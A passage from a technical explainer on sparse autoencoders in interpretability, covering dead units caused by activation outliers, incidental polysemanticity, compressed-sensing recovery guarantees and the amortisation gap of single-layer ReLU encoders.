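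Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many of these deaths to the activation vectors. With the same TopK design, almost no units died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In the layers with many dead units, a few neurons had large values that hardly changed between inputs.

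Suppose that one neuron is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A hidden unit with a weight of 0.01 on that neuron starts with a constant +10 and fires for every input. A unit with a weight of −0.01 starts with −10 and never fires. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the biases start at zero, the share of units that ReLU keeps off for every input should be about

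Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1, the share is practically zero. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%. It can't exceed 50%, because about half of the random rows point towards the average vector. TopK autoencoders can lose many more units, since a unit must also be among the k largest to fire. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of units that ReLU kept off was 0.82.

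Some of these units start firing again. In autoencoders that subtract a learned offset from y, the units that still fire keep training this offset. As it approaches the average vector, the constant −10 in the example shrinks and the unit can fire again. But when γ was high, 75% to 90% of the units were still dead after two million steps. Subtracting the average vector before training begins is much faster, and reduced the share of units dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost zero on the protein model ESM3.

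A unit can also be nearly dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found units in very sparse autoencoders that fired only occasionally, with long gaps in between, which suggests that training had settled in a poor local minimum.

### One feature spread over many units

So far, each feature has had a matching column. At the start of training, however, the weights are random and every feature affects many units slightly. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) studies how an L1 penalty concentrates a feature on a single unit. Their earlier post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, derives this for a network simpler than a sparse autoencoder.

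The inputs to this network are the features themselves. Each input is a list of n feature strengths, with a 1 for one feature and a 0 for every other. The hidden layer has m units, where m is at least n, so there is enough room for every feature to have its own. Let Wᵢ be the list of m weights that connect feature i to the hidden units. The hidden layer has no ReLU, so when feature i is active its activations are simply Wᵢ, and they can be negative. The decoder uses the same weights as the encoder, followed by a ReLU, so output j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). Output i should be 1 and the others should be 0. Adding up the squared errors and the L1 penalty gives the loss

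Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

Differentiating with respect to Wᵢ gives a factor of 4 in the first two terms. If we divide by 4, and let λ stand for a quarter of its old value from here on, gradient descent in very small steps follows

dWᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ)

where t is training time. Lecomte and colleagues describe the three terms as forces. The first, feature benefit, stretches Wᵢ towards length one. The second, interference, pushes Wᵢ away from the weights of other features that point in similar directions. The third, regularisation, pushes every non-zero weight towards zero with the same strength.

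Ignore interference for now, and drop the subscript. A weight of size w then changes at the rate

(1 − ‖W‖²)w − λ = (1 − ‖W‖²)(w − θ), where θ = λ/(1 − ‖W‖²)

The upward push is proportional to the weight, but the downward push is constant. Weights larger than θ therefore grow, and weights smaller than θ shrink until they reach zero.

For example, take W = (0.6, 0.5, 0.1) and λ = 0.05. The squared length is 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.62, so θ = 0.05/0.38 ≈ 0.13. The first two weights grow, at rates of 0.178 and 0.140, and the third shrinks at a rate of 0.012. As the first two grow, the length of W approaches one, so the upward push weakens and θ rises. The third weight reaches zero at about t = 2.5, when the other two are roughly 0.75 and 0.60. By then θ is close to 0.6, and it soon exceeds the second weight, which then starts to shrink. At about t = 30, only the first weight is left.

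The gap between any two non-zero weights grows at a rate proportional to its size, so without interference their order never changes and the weight that starts largest always wins. The winning weight stops just short of one, where (1 − w²)w = λ. In the example it stops at 0.974, so there is some shrinkage here too. Since (1 − w²)w is at most 0.385, a larger λ would drive every weight to zero.

This takes a time of order 1/λ, which is 20 in the example. To see why, suppose that k weights of similar size remain and that W has a length of about one. Each weight is then about 1/√k, and the L1 norm is about √k. The length changes slowly, so the first and third forces must nearly balance along W, which makes 1 − ‖W‖² about λ√k. The gaps grow at this rate, so the contest slows down as weights drop out. Under some assumptions about the initial weights, *Incidental polysemanticity* derives that the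 number of weights left at time t falls roughly as 1/(λt)², reaching one after a time of order 1/λ. The paper compares these predictions with a simulation of 100,000 weights with λ = 0.00001, again without interference.

The competition between hidden units depends on using the same weights to encode and decode. In a sparse autoencoder with a separate decoder, duplicate columns can share a feature without increasing the L1 penalty, so the feature need not end up with a single unit.

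### Two features on the same unit

Each feature ends up on the unit where its weight was largest at the start, and nothing prevents two features from ending up on the same unit. Lecomte and colleagues call this accidental sharing incidental polysemanticity.

Interference sometimes stops the two features from sharing a unit. If there are at least as many units as features, interference is weak at first, because random initial weights make the dot products between features small. It becomes important later, when Wᵢ and Wⱼ may each have only one large weight left. If these weights are on the same unit and have the same sign, the dot product is positive. Interference then pushes both weights toward zero, and at least one soon reaches it.

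If two features share a unit and their weights on it have opposite signs, training does not separate them. Suppose Wᵢ is 1 on the unit, Wⱼ is −1, and all their other weights are zero. Feature i gives the unit an activation of 1, so output i is 1 and output j is ReLU(−1) = 0. Feature j gives an activation of −1, and the outputs are again correct. The reconstruction is perfect, and the L1 penalty is the same as with separate units.

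It is easy to estimate how often this happens. Two features have their largest weights on the same unit with probability 1/m, and those weights have opposite signs half the time. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic units is about

n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/4m

The researchers tested this with n = 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units. The formula predicts about 64 polysemantic units with 256 hidden units and 4 with 4,096. The counts followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. All the trained weights were either zero or close to ±1, so each feature ended up with a single unit, even when it shared that unit with another feature.

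Adding enough units to avoid sharing therefore makes the hidden layer very large. For 256 features, the expected number of shared units falls below one only with more than 16,384 hidden units. A proof about feature recovery in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) similarly requires at least n² units so that, with high probability, each feature starts with a unit that focuses on it alone.

Because these collisions depend on the starting point, changing the training process might take fewer resources. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a shared unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy ends up with one feature, but the post doesn't test this. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* tested a different starting point, with initial biases that were negative on average, and trained without an L1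 penalty. These networks reached a lower loss than the best L1 model and were about as monosemantic. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the hidden layer can produce incidental polysemanticity, so L1 isn't its only cause.

The formula doesn't apply directly to sparse autoencoders. Features can share a unit in this way only if hidden activations can be negative, and the ReLU in a sparse autoencoder's hidden layer prevents that. Some researchers would like to allow negative activations, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether opposite signs need separate units at all. Small random differences at the start can probably determine which unit represents a feature in sparse autoencoders too.

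### Data with one feature at a time

A commenter on the post objected that the result probably depends on never having two features in the same input. The commenter expected far fewer polysemantic units, and perhaps none after enough training, if each feature appeared independently with some reasonable probability. One author agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. The author expected the largest weight to win most of the time anyway, and said it would be good to measure the effect.

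If features i and j share a hidden unit with weights 1 and −1, their contributions cancel when both are present. The hidden activation is 0 and both outputs are 0 instead of 1, giving a squared error of 2. Separate units would reconstruct the input correctly.

But this added loss may come too late to separate features that already share a unit. Giving one of them a small weight ε on an empty unit raises the L1 penalty in proportion to ε, but changes the outputs only in proportion to ε², because the signal passes through the new weight in both the encoder and the decoder. For small ε, the increase in the penalty is larger than the effect of the changed outputs, so gradient descent removes the new weight. Features that often occur together are therefore more likely to separate early in training, while their weights are still spread over many units, though nobody in the exchange had run the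 experiment.

The commenter also asked why the model needs an L1 penalty, since sharing a unit doesn't increase the loss even without one. The author replied that without the penalty, you could freely rotate the hidden layer, so saying that a particular unit represents two features would mean little.

The same author thought, but did not prove, that every solution with the lowest loss is aligned with the axes. This follows from the earlier result that a vector's L1 norm is never less than its length. If Wᵢ has length r, the loss for feature i is at least (1 − r²)² + λr, with equality only if Wᵢ has at most one non-zero weight and there is no interference. With at least as many units as features, all features can meet both conditions at once, at the r that minimises this bound. So every solution with the lowest loss must meet them, including those in which two features share a unit with opposite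 signs.

This proof covers only the lowest possible loss, but training can stop at a local minimum with a higher loss. The paper's theory of training is strongest when it leaves out interference. It cannot yet predict how all three forces act together, or how often a feature's largest initial weight stays the largest until the end of training.

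## When known overlapping vectors can be separated

Even if training gives every feature its own column, the autoencoder must still determine which features are active in each activation vector. To study this step alone, suppose we know all the feature vectors and want only the code x in y = F x. This is a problem in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) proposes using that theory to extract features from neural activity.

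### Linear readouts and interference

A linear readout estimates each feature's strength as the dot product of y with a fixed probe vector. If the probes are the rows of an n × m matrix W, the estimates are W y = WF x. These are correct for every x only if WF is the n × n identity matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. F has rank at most m, and multiplying it by W can't raise that. The identity has rank n, so when there are more features than neurons (n > m), no W gives correct estimates for every x.

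The same limit applies for sparse inputs. When only feature i is active, with strength 1, the estimates are column i of WF, so WF must be the identity even if the readout only has to be exact for every single-feature input.

Features with overlapping directions can still be read out exactly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives an example with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular. Each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so both readouts are exact. For the directions (1, 0) and (1/2, √3/2), the probes (1, −1/√3) and (0, 2/√3) work. This method fails for a third feature in the same plane, because its probe would have to be perpendicular to both of the other directions, and only the zero vector is.

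We can also calculate how much interference is unavoidable. Scale each probe so that it responds with exactly 1 to its own feature. The diagonal entries of WF are then 1, and every other entry is the response of one feature's probe to another feature. The squares of these other entries add up to at least

n(n − m)/m

This bound follows from the singular values of WF, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. Their sum is at least the sum of the diagonal entries, which is n. At most m of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least m × (n/m)² = n²/m. For any matrix, the sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared entries. The squared diagonal entries contribute n, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

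For the three vectors at 120°, the bound is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. With W = Fᵀ, the six off-diagonal entries are each −1/2 and their squares sum to 1.5, so no other arrangement or set of probes has less interference. Multiplying all the probes by 2/3 would lower the total squared error from 1.5 to 1, but each readout would then give only two thirds of its feature's strength.

If the interference is spread evenly over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each entry has size √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For unit vectors, this value is also a lower bound on the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different columns. When n is much larger than m, the bound is about 1/√m. A million features in 4,096 dimensions must have a coherence of at least about 0.0156.

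### When only one sparse code fits

Two codes x and z produce the same activation vector y exactly when F(x − z) = 0. If x and z each have at most k non-zero entries, x − z has at most 2k. So if every set of 2k columns of F is linearly independent, meaning that a combination of them is zero only when all its coefficients are zero, then no two different k-sparse codes produce the same y.

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, gave the name "spark" to the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. The code is unique if 2k is less than the spark. This condition can't be relaxed, because if 2k columns are dependent, some combination of them sums to zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two different codes for the same vector. In the running example, f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0 becomes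 f₁ + f₂ = −f₃. The spark is 3, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

Any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so k can be at most m/2. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* that columns with independent, normally distributed entries reach this limit with probability 1. In 4,096 dimensions, that would allow up to 2,048 active features.

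Features in a trained network may be arranged in ways that make them harder to separate. Suppose g and h are perpendicular features and a third feature points halfway between them, along (g + h)/√2. When g and h are both active with strength 1, y is the same as when only the third feature is active, with strength √2. No decoder can distinguish these cases from y alone, however many dimensions the layer has.

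Even when the sparse code is unique, we still need a way to find it. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million, so we can't try them all. Finding the sparsest code is also NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

### Finding the code by minimising the L1 norm

A practical alternative is to find the code with the smallest L1 norm that satisfies F z = y. This is equivalent to minimising the autoencoder's loss with the dictionary fixed at F, in the limit where λ goes to zero and shrinkage disappears. Unlike minimising the number of non-zero entries, this problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and linear programming can solve it efficiently.

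The smallest L1 norm doesn't always belong to the sparsest code. Donoho and Elad proved that it does whenever some code for y has

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

non-zero entries. That code is then both the sparsest one and the only one with the smallest L1 norm.

The proof in Bruckstein and colleagues limits how much of the difference between two codes can fall on the active features. Let z be another code for the same y, and let e = z − x, so that F e = 0. Taking the dot product with fᵢ gives

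eᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ (fᵢ·fⱼ)eⱼ

Each dot product has size at most μ, so |eᵢ| ≤ μ(‖e‖₁ − |eᵢ|). Rearranging gives |eᵢ| ≤ ‖e‖₁ μ/(1 + μ), so no entry makes up more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the total change.

Changing the active entries can lower the L1 norm by at most the total size of those changes. Changing the inactive entries raises it by the full size of the changes, because those entries start at zero. The norm therefore rises if the k active entries account for less than half of the total change. This is guaranteed when kμ/(1 + μ) < 1/2, which is equivalent to k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

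For the 120° vectors, μ = 1/2 and the bound is 1.5, so it guarantees recovery only for k = 1. An exact calculation gives the same limit. Any two codes for the same vector differ by a multiple of (1, 1, 1), and each entry makes up one third of that difference's L1 norm. Recovery is guaranteed if any k entries make up less than half of the norm, which is true for k = 1 but not for k = 2, where they make up two thirds.

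Orthogonal matching pursuit is a simpler method with the same guarantee. It first picks the column that best matches y. After each choice, it recalculates the strengths of all the columns chosen so far, then picks the column that best matches what is left of y. Bruckstein and colleagues caution that the two methods often behave differently in practice despite having the same guarantee.

Coherence is easy to compute but gives a weak guarantee. Since μ is at least about 1/√m, the bound on k is at most about √m/2. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it covers at most 32 active features, far fewer than the 2,048 for which the code can be unique. Coherence also depends only on the closest pair of columns. If two features out of a million have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the theorem guarantees only k = 1, even if all the other features are almost perpendicular.

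### The restricted isometry property

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, obtained much better guarantees by considering groups of columns instead of pairs. For each number s, they define δₛ as the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖F x‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖x‖²

for every s-sparse x. An isometry is a map that preserves lengths, and F has the restricted isometry property if it nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. If δₛ = 0, any s columns are perpendicular unit vectors. If δₛ = 1, some combination of s columns may cancel out completely.

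If δ₂ₖ < 1, a k-sparse code is unique, because F can't map the difference between two such codes to zero. L1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code under the somewhat stronger condition δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < 1, which follows from Candès and Tao's theorem. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a later result by Candès that δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 is enough.

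These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, the code (1, 1, 0)/√2 has length one and produces a vector of squared length 1/2, while (1, −1, 0)/√2 produces one of squared length 3/2. So δ₂ = 1/2, which is above 0.41, yet L1 minimisation recovers each feature when it is active alone.

The advantage of the restricted isometry property is that random matrices have it in surprisingly few dimensions. Suppose that the entries of F are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1/m. The probability that a particular set of k columns is far from perpendicular shrinks exponentially as m grows. The number of such sets grows roughly like e raised to the power k ln(n/k), up to a constant in the exponent. For all of them to be nearly perpendicular at once, it is therefore enough to have

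m ≈ C k ln(n/k)

for some constant C. The number of dimensions grows almost in proportion to the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. With 100 features active, going from one million features to two million adds only about 69C dimensions.

The constants in the original proof were very pessimistic. When there are twice as many features as dimensions, the proof covers only codes in which at most about one feature in 4,300 is active. Candes and Tao tested L1 minimisation on random problems of this shape, including some with 512 unknowns and 256 measurements. It recovered the code every time when at most about 17% of the entries (87 out of 512) were non-zero.

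Real codes may have many small entries instead of exact zeros. Candes and Tao extended their result to codes whose sorted entries shrink at least as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The L1 solution is then nearly as accurate as if we had known which entries were largest and kept only those. This requires more measurements than the number of entries we would have kept, by a factor that grows logarithmically.

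### What non-negative codes change

These theorems allow features to have negative strengths, but the activations in a ReLU autoencoder are never negative. In the running example, pairs of features can be recovered only if negative strengths are ruled out.

Every code for a given y has the form x + t(1, 1, 1), so minimising the L1 norm just means choosing t. If entries can be negative, the sum of their absolute values is smallest when we subtract the median entry from all three. If they can't, we can subtract only until the smallest entry reaches zero. The results are:

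| True code | Lowest L1, negative entries allowed | Lowest L1, non-negative entries only |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0, −0.4) | (1, 0.4, 0) |
| (1, 0.8, 0.5) | (0.2, 0, −0.3) | (0.5, 0.3, 0) |

If negative entries are allowed, L1 minimisation chooses (0, 0, −1) over the true code (1, 1, 0), because both produce the same y and their L1 norms are 1 and 2. If entries must be non-negative, it recovers every pair of active features at any strengths, because the third entry is already zero and subtracting the same amount from all three would make it negative. It fails when all three features are active. For example, the true code (1, 0.8, 0.5) has a norm of 2.3, but subtracting 0.5 from each entry gives (0.5, 0.3, 0), which produces the same y with a norm of 0.8.

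In general, non-negativity restricts how two codes can differ. If x and z are both non-negative and k-sparse, z − x has at most k positive entries, all where z is active, and at most k negative entries, all where x is active. A combination of the vectors that sums to zero therefore causes ambiguity only if it has at most k positive and at most k negative coefficients. The combination (1, 1, 1) has three positive coefficients, so it can't be the difference between two non-negative codes with at most two active features each.

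We can also see this in a drawing. With non-negative codes of L1 norm at most 1, the reachable points form the triangle whose corners are the tips of the three arrows. Each edge joins two features, and each point on it has only one code of norm 1, which mixes those two features. Allowing negative entries adds the tips of the three opposite arrows as corners, turning the triangle into a hexagon. No edge of the hexagon joins f₁ to f₂, because −f₃ lies between them.

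This benefit shrinks quickly as we add features to the plane. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found for five features in two dimensions, adjacent features are 72° apart. L1 minimisation with non-negative codes recovers any two adjacent features. But if a feature's two neighbours are both active at strength 1, their vectors add up to 0.618 times the vector of the feature between them. L1 minimisation then returns the middle feature alone, because that code has an L1 norm of 0.618, while the correct code has a norm of 2. Both codes are non-negative, so the non-negativity constraint doesn't prevent this error.

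Iterative shrinkage methods compute such codes for larger problems by alternating a gradient step on the reconstruction loss with soft thresholding. When codes are non-negative and the penalty is negligible, one simple version repeatedly adds (2/3)Fᵀ(y − F z) to z and sets negative entries to zero. Starting from z = 0 with y = f₁ + f₂, it produces (0.33, 0.33, 0), (0.56, 0.56, 0) and (0.70, 0.70, 0), and converges to (1, 1, 0). Each step corrects the code by comparing its reconstruction with y, which a single-layer encoder cannot do.

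### How many dimensions linear and nonlinear recovery need

A linear readout can't be exact, but a small error might be acceptable. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions the readout needs to estimate every strength to within ε, for every k-sparse code with strengths between −1 and 1.

If the probes are the feature vectors themselves, each active feature adds interference of at most μ, so k active features cause an error of at most kμ. The error is therefore below ε if μ is below ε/k. Random directions have a coherence of roughly √(ln(n)/m), so a number of dimensions m proportional to k² ln(n)/ε² is enough.

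Choosing better probes or directions can't improve this by much. Garg and colleagues proved that for a fixed ε, every linear readout needs at least on the order of

(k²/ln k) ln(n/k)

dimensions. Their proof extends the rank argument. A low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a fairly large entry somewhere else. This also holds for the part of WF that belongs to any large enough group of features, so interfering pairs must be common. If m is too small, some probe must respond with a size of more than ε/k to each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, and if those k features are all active at full strength, the error exceeds ε.

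*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear recovery for a million features with 100 active at once. It estimates that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, while linear recovery with a small error needs about 20,000. Many language models have layers with 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one.

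Both estimates leave out constant factors. The first is 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920, and the second is (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) = 20,000. In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues with random, known feature vectors, an L1 solver began to recover the codes almost perfectly at about twice the number of dimensions given by the first formula, or about 47 dimensions for 100 features with 10 active. Doubling the first estimate gives about 1,840, still well below 4,096. But they fitted the factor of two with only 50 to 200 features and 3 to 10 active, so applying it to a million features is a large extrapolation.

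The figure of 20,000 is less secure. Garg and colleagues state their lower bound for errors above √5 k^1.5/√n, which is about 2.2 here, more than twice the greatest possible strength of a feature. For a million features in 20,000 dimensions, the interference bound gives 0.007 per pair when interference is evenly spread. If 100 active features all interfere with a readout in the same direction, the error is 0.7. A linear readout therefore needs more than 20,000 dimensions to keep the error small for every possible combination of active features.

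Such unlucky combinations may be rare, however. With random directions, the interference from different features usually cancels in part, so the typical error grows like √(k/m) instead of k/√m. Vompa proved that if the feature vectors are random and we fix the set of active features in advance, a number of dimensions proportional to k ln n is enough for a linear readout to have a small error with high probability. Without noise, the condition is

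m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/p)

where p is the allowed probability of failure. For a million features, 100 active, ε = 0.5 and p = 1%, this gives about 15,300 dimensions. It grows with k at the same rate as the requirement for L1 recovery, so the quadratic cost of linear recovery comes from demanding success on every combination. L1 minimisation meets that demand without the quadratic cost, and its codes are exact.

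A linear readout should typically work quite well in 4,096 dimensions. If 100 random features are active at strength 1, the interference in each readout has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16. If we count every feature with a readout above 0.7 as active, we would get about 4 false alarms among the million features and miss about 3 of the 100 active ones.

The readout does much worse if feature strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the interference falls to 0.09, so a threshold of 0.4 keeps false alarms at about 5, but it also misses about 40 of the 100 active features because their strengths are too low. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't substantially reduce the number of dimensions needed in the worst case. This is directly relevant to sparse autoencoders because their encoders use the same kind of probe.

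## What a single-layer encoder can recover

L1 minimisation solves a new problem for every activation vector y, adjusting the whole code until it fits. A sparse autoencoder computes z = ReLU(W y + b) once, with the same weights for every input. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because most of the computation goes into learning a general rule that is then quick to apply. In the experiments of *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder was about 11,000 times as fast as orthogonal matching pursuit.

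The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder can represent the best code for every input and training finds the right weights. A linear map followed by ReLU often fails the first condition, even for three features in a plane.

### One pass over the three vectors

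Suppose that W = Fᵀ and the biases are zero. Before ReLU, each unit's value is its own feature's strength minus half the sum of the other two strengths. This gives:

| True code | Before ReLU | Encoder's code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |

The encoder recovers a single feature exactly. When two features are active, each lowers the other's value by half its own strength, so the encoder outputs zero for the weaker feature if it is at most half as strong as the other. L1 minimisation with non-negative codes recovers all three codes in the table.

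Garg and colleagues call interference positive if it raises a feature's readout and negative if it lowers it. Negative interference is harmless at an inactive unit, because ReLU sets the negative readout to zero. At an active unit it removes part of the real signal, which ReLU can't restore. Doubling all the encoder weights would correct the readout of (1, 1, 0), but it would also turn (1, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0).

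The vector y does contain enough information to do better. If at most two features are active, the strength of the first is

x₁ = ReLU(y₁ + |y₂|/√3)

This holds because y₁ = x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2 and |y₂|/√3 = |x₂ − x₃|/2, so their sum is x₁ minus the smaller of x₂ and x₃. If either x₂ or x₃ is zero, the sum is x₁. If both are active, x₁ must be zero, so the sum is negative and ReLU returns zero.

No single linear-ReLU unit can compute the first feature's strength. Such a unit is active on one side of a straight line, and changing its bias only shifts that line. With zero bias, the active side covers 180° of the plane, but the first feature is active over 240°, from f₃ through f₁ to f₂. Its strength also follows two linear rules, y₁ + y₂/√3 above the horizontal axis and y₁ − y₂/√3 below it.

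Two layers are enough to recover the strengths. The first layer computes ReLU(y₁), ReLU(−y₁), ReLU(y₂) and ReLU(−y₂). The difference between the first two values is y₁ and the sum of the last two is |y₂|, so a unit in the second layer can combine them into x₁. The same construction, rotated by 120°, gives the other two strengths.

Another option is to keep the simple encoder and correct its output. Vompa's IHT-SAE does this by repeatedly comparing its reconstruction with y and updating the code. Each update takes about as much computation as the original encoder. A basic version is the iterative method from the previous section, with a step size of 1 instead of 2/3 and the encoder's code as its starting point. Starting from the (0.8, 0, 0) in the table, the first update restores the missing feature, giving (0.8, 0.3, 0). The second gives (0.95, 0.3, 0), and further updates approach the true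 (1, 0.4, 0).

### The amortisation gap theorem

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this failure is general. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- There are more features than dimensions (n > m).
- The possible inputs include every code with at most k active features, where k is at least 2.
- F has the restricted isometry property and m is at least k log(n/k), so that compressed sensing can recover the codes.
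- The encoder is a single linear map followed by a nonlinearity, which is ReLU in the proof.

Under these conditions, no choice of weights recovers every code.

For the proof, suppose that unit i is correct for every input. When feature i is active alone with strength 1, the unit's value before ReLU must be 1. When only feature j is active, the value must be at most zero. When both are active with strength 1, the value must again be 1. The map is linear, so the value for the pair is the sum of the values for the two features alone, and feature j must contribute exactly zero. Repeating this for every pair shows that WF must be the identity matrix, which is impossible because the identity has rank n and WF has rank at most m < n.

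This also explains why the theorem needs k to be at least 2. If features only ever appear alone, ReLU removes the effect of negative entries in WF, such as the −1/2s in the running example, but when two features appear together, those entries can change the output. The theorem assumes the restricted isometry property to ensure that the codes are recoverable in principle, so that the failure can be attributed to the encoder. The contradiction itself does not use this property.

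O'Neill and colleagues write the proof without biases and correctly state that it generalises to encoders with them. The bias adds the same amount whether or not feature j is present, so feature j must still contribute zero. The unit must stay off when no feature is active, so its bias can't be positive, and feature i must contribute at least 1. WF is therefore a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which again has rank n.

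### All codes or most codes

The amortisation gap theorem is consistent with earlier proofs by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019) that shallow ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the earlier results assume codes drawn at random and weights that start close to the true dictionary. Those results also guarantee only approximate recovery, or recovery with high probability. The amortisation gap theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code, so a single failure makes the gap non-zero. It gives no lower bound on the size of the gap or the frequency of errors.

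With random feature directions, the errors can be moderate. In the earlier example of a million features, a simple threshold found nearly all the active ones, but interference added an error of about 0.16 to each strength. There is some evidence that trained autoencoders also identify active features better than they estimate strengths. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* tested one design in which the encoder and matching pursuit chose about 82% of the same units, and the paper attributes the measured gap between the two methods to the way matching pursuit recalculates the units' strengths.

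Errors can be much worse for combinations that were missing from the training data. Suppose that in the running example, f₁ appears with f₂, and f₂ with f₃, but f₁ never appears with f₃. If the first unit has weights (1, 1/√3) and the third has weights (−1, −1/√3), both are exactly right for every training input. But if f₁ and f₃ appear together, each with strength 1, their contributions cancel in both units, which output zero.

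Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried this split on three features in two dimensions. The autoencoder failed to recover the withheld pair, even when they trained it on the true codes, while sparse coding recovered all three features up to scaling. An L1 solver given F doesn't depend on which combinations appeared in training. In their larger experiments, however, the learned dictionary was a bigger problem than the encoder, so a better encoder alone would not have been enough.

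Klindt and colleagues, two of whom helped prove the theorem, consider it an open question which methods could close the gap for tens of millions of features.

### What a bias can repair

A negative bias can remove false activations caused by positive interference. In the pentagon of five features in a plane, adjacent features have a dot product of 0.309. With W = Fᵀ and no bias, a single feature of strength 1 also activates its two neighbours' hidden units at 0.309. A bias of −0.309 reduces these false activations to zero but lowers the correct activation to 0.691. Dividing all the weights and biases by 0.691 restores it to 1, which makes the encoder exact for features that appear one at a time and always have strength 1.

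Recovery is no longer exact when feature strengths vary. A feature of strength 0.5 produces an activation of 0.28. A feature of strength 2 produces 2.45, and its neighbours become active again at 0.45. These errors occur because the interference grows with the strength of the feature that causes it, while the bias stays the same.

Correcting negative interference requires a positive bias. In the running example, a bias of +0.5 gives the right answer for (1, 1, 0) but turns (1, 0, 0) into (1.5, 0, 0). The L1 penalty pushes the bias in the negative direction, which weakens the signal further. With λ = 1 and f₁ and f₂ both active at strength 2, the bias of −0.5 that suits single features gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of the best code, (1, 1, 0).

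Biases are more useful when there are many features and interference is random. Vompa gives the condition under which a threshold finds exactly the active features: every active feature must have a larger readout than every inactive one. But a ReLU unit also subtracts its threshold from the active features' readouts. In the example with a million features, a bias of −0.7 would lower a typical correct activation from 1 to 0.3. Scaling it back up to 1 would raise the interference error from 0.16 to about 0.5. A JumpReLU unit doesn't subtract its threshold, so the error would stay near 0.16.

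### The weights that minimise reconstruction loss

The theorem rules out perfect weights but does not determine which weights are best. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to derive the best weights in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that the features are independent, and that each is absent with probability S and otherwise has a positive strength. Their autoencoder has tied weights and no biases, so its output is Wᵀ ReLU(W y). They also leave out the L1 penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction loss.

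Their first theorem states that W = Fᵀ minimises this loss if there are at least n hidden units and if the feature vectors that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The order of the units is arbitrary, and any spare units have zero weights. They then use two examples to show what this encoder does to a code.

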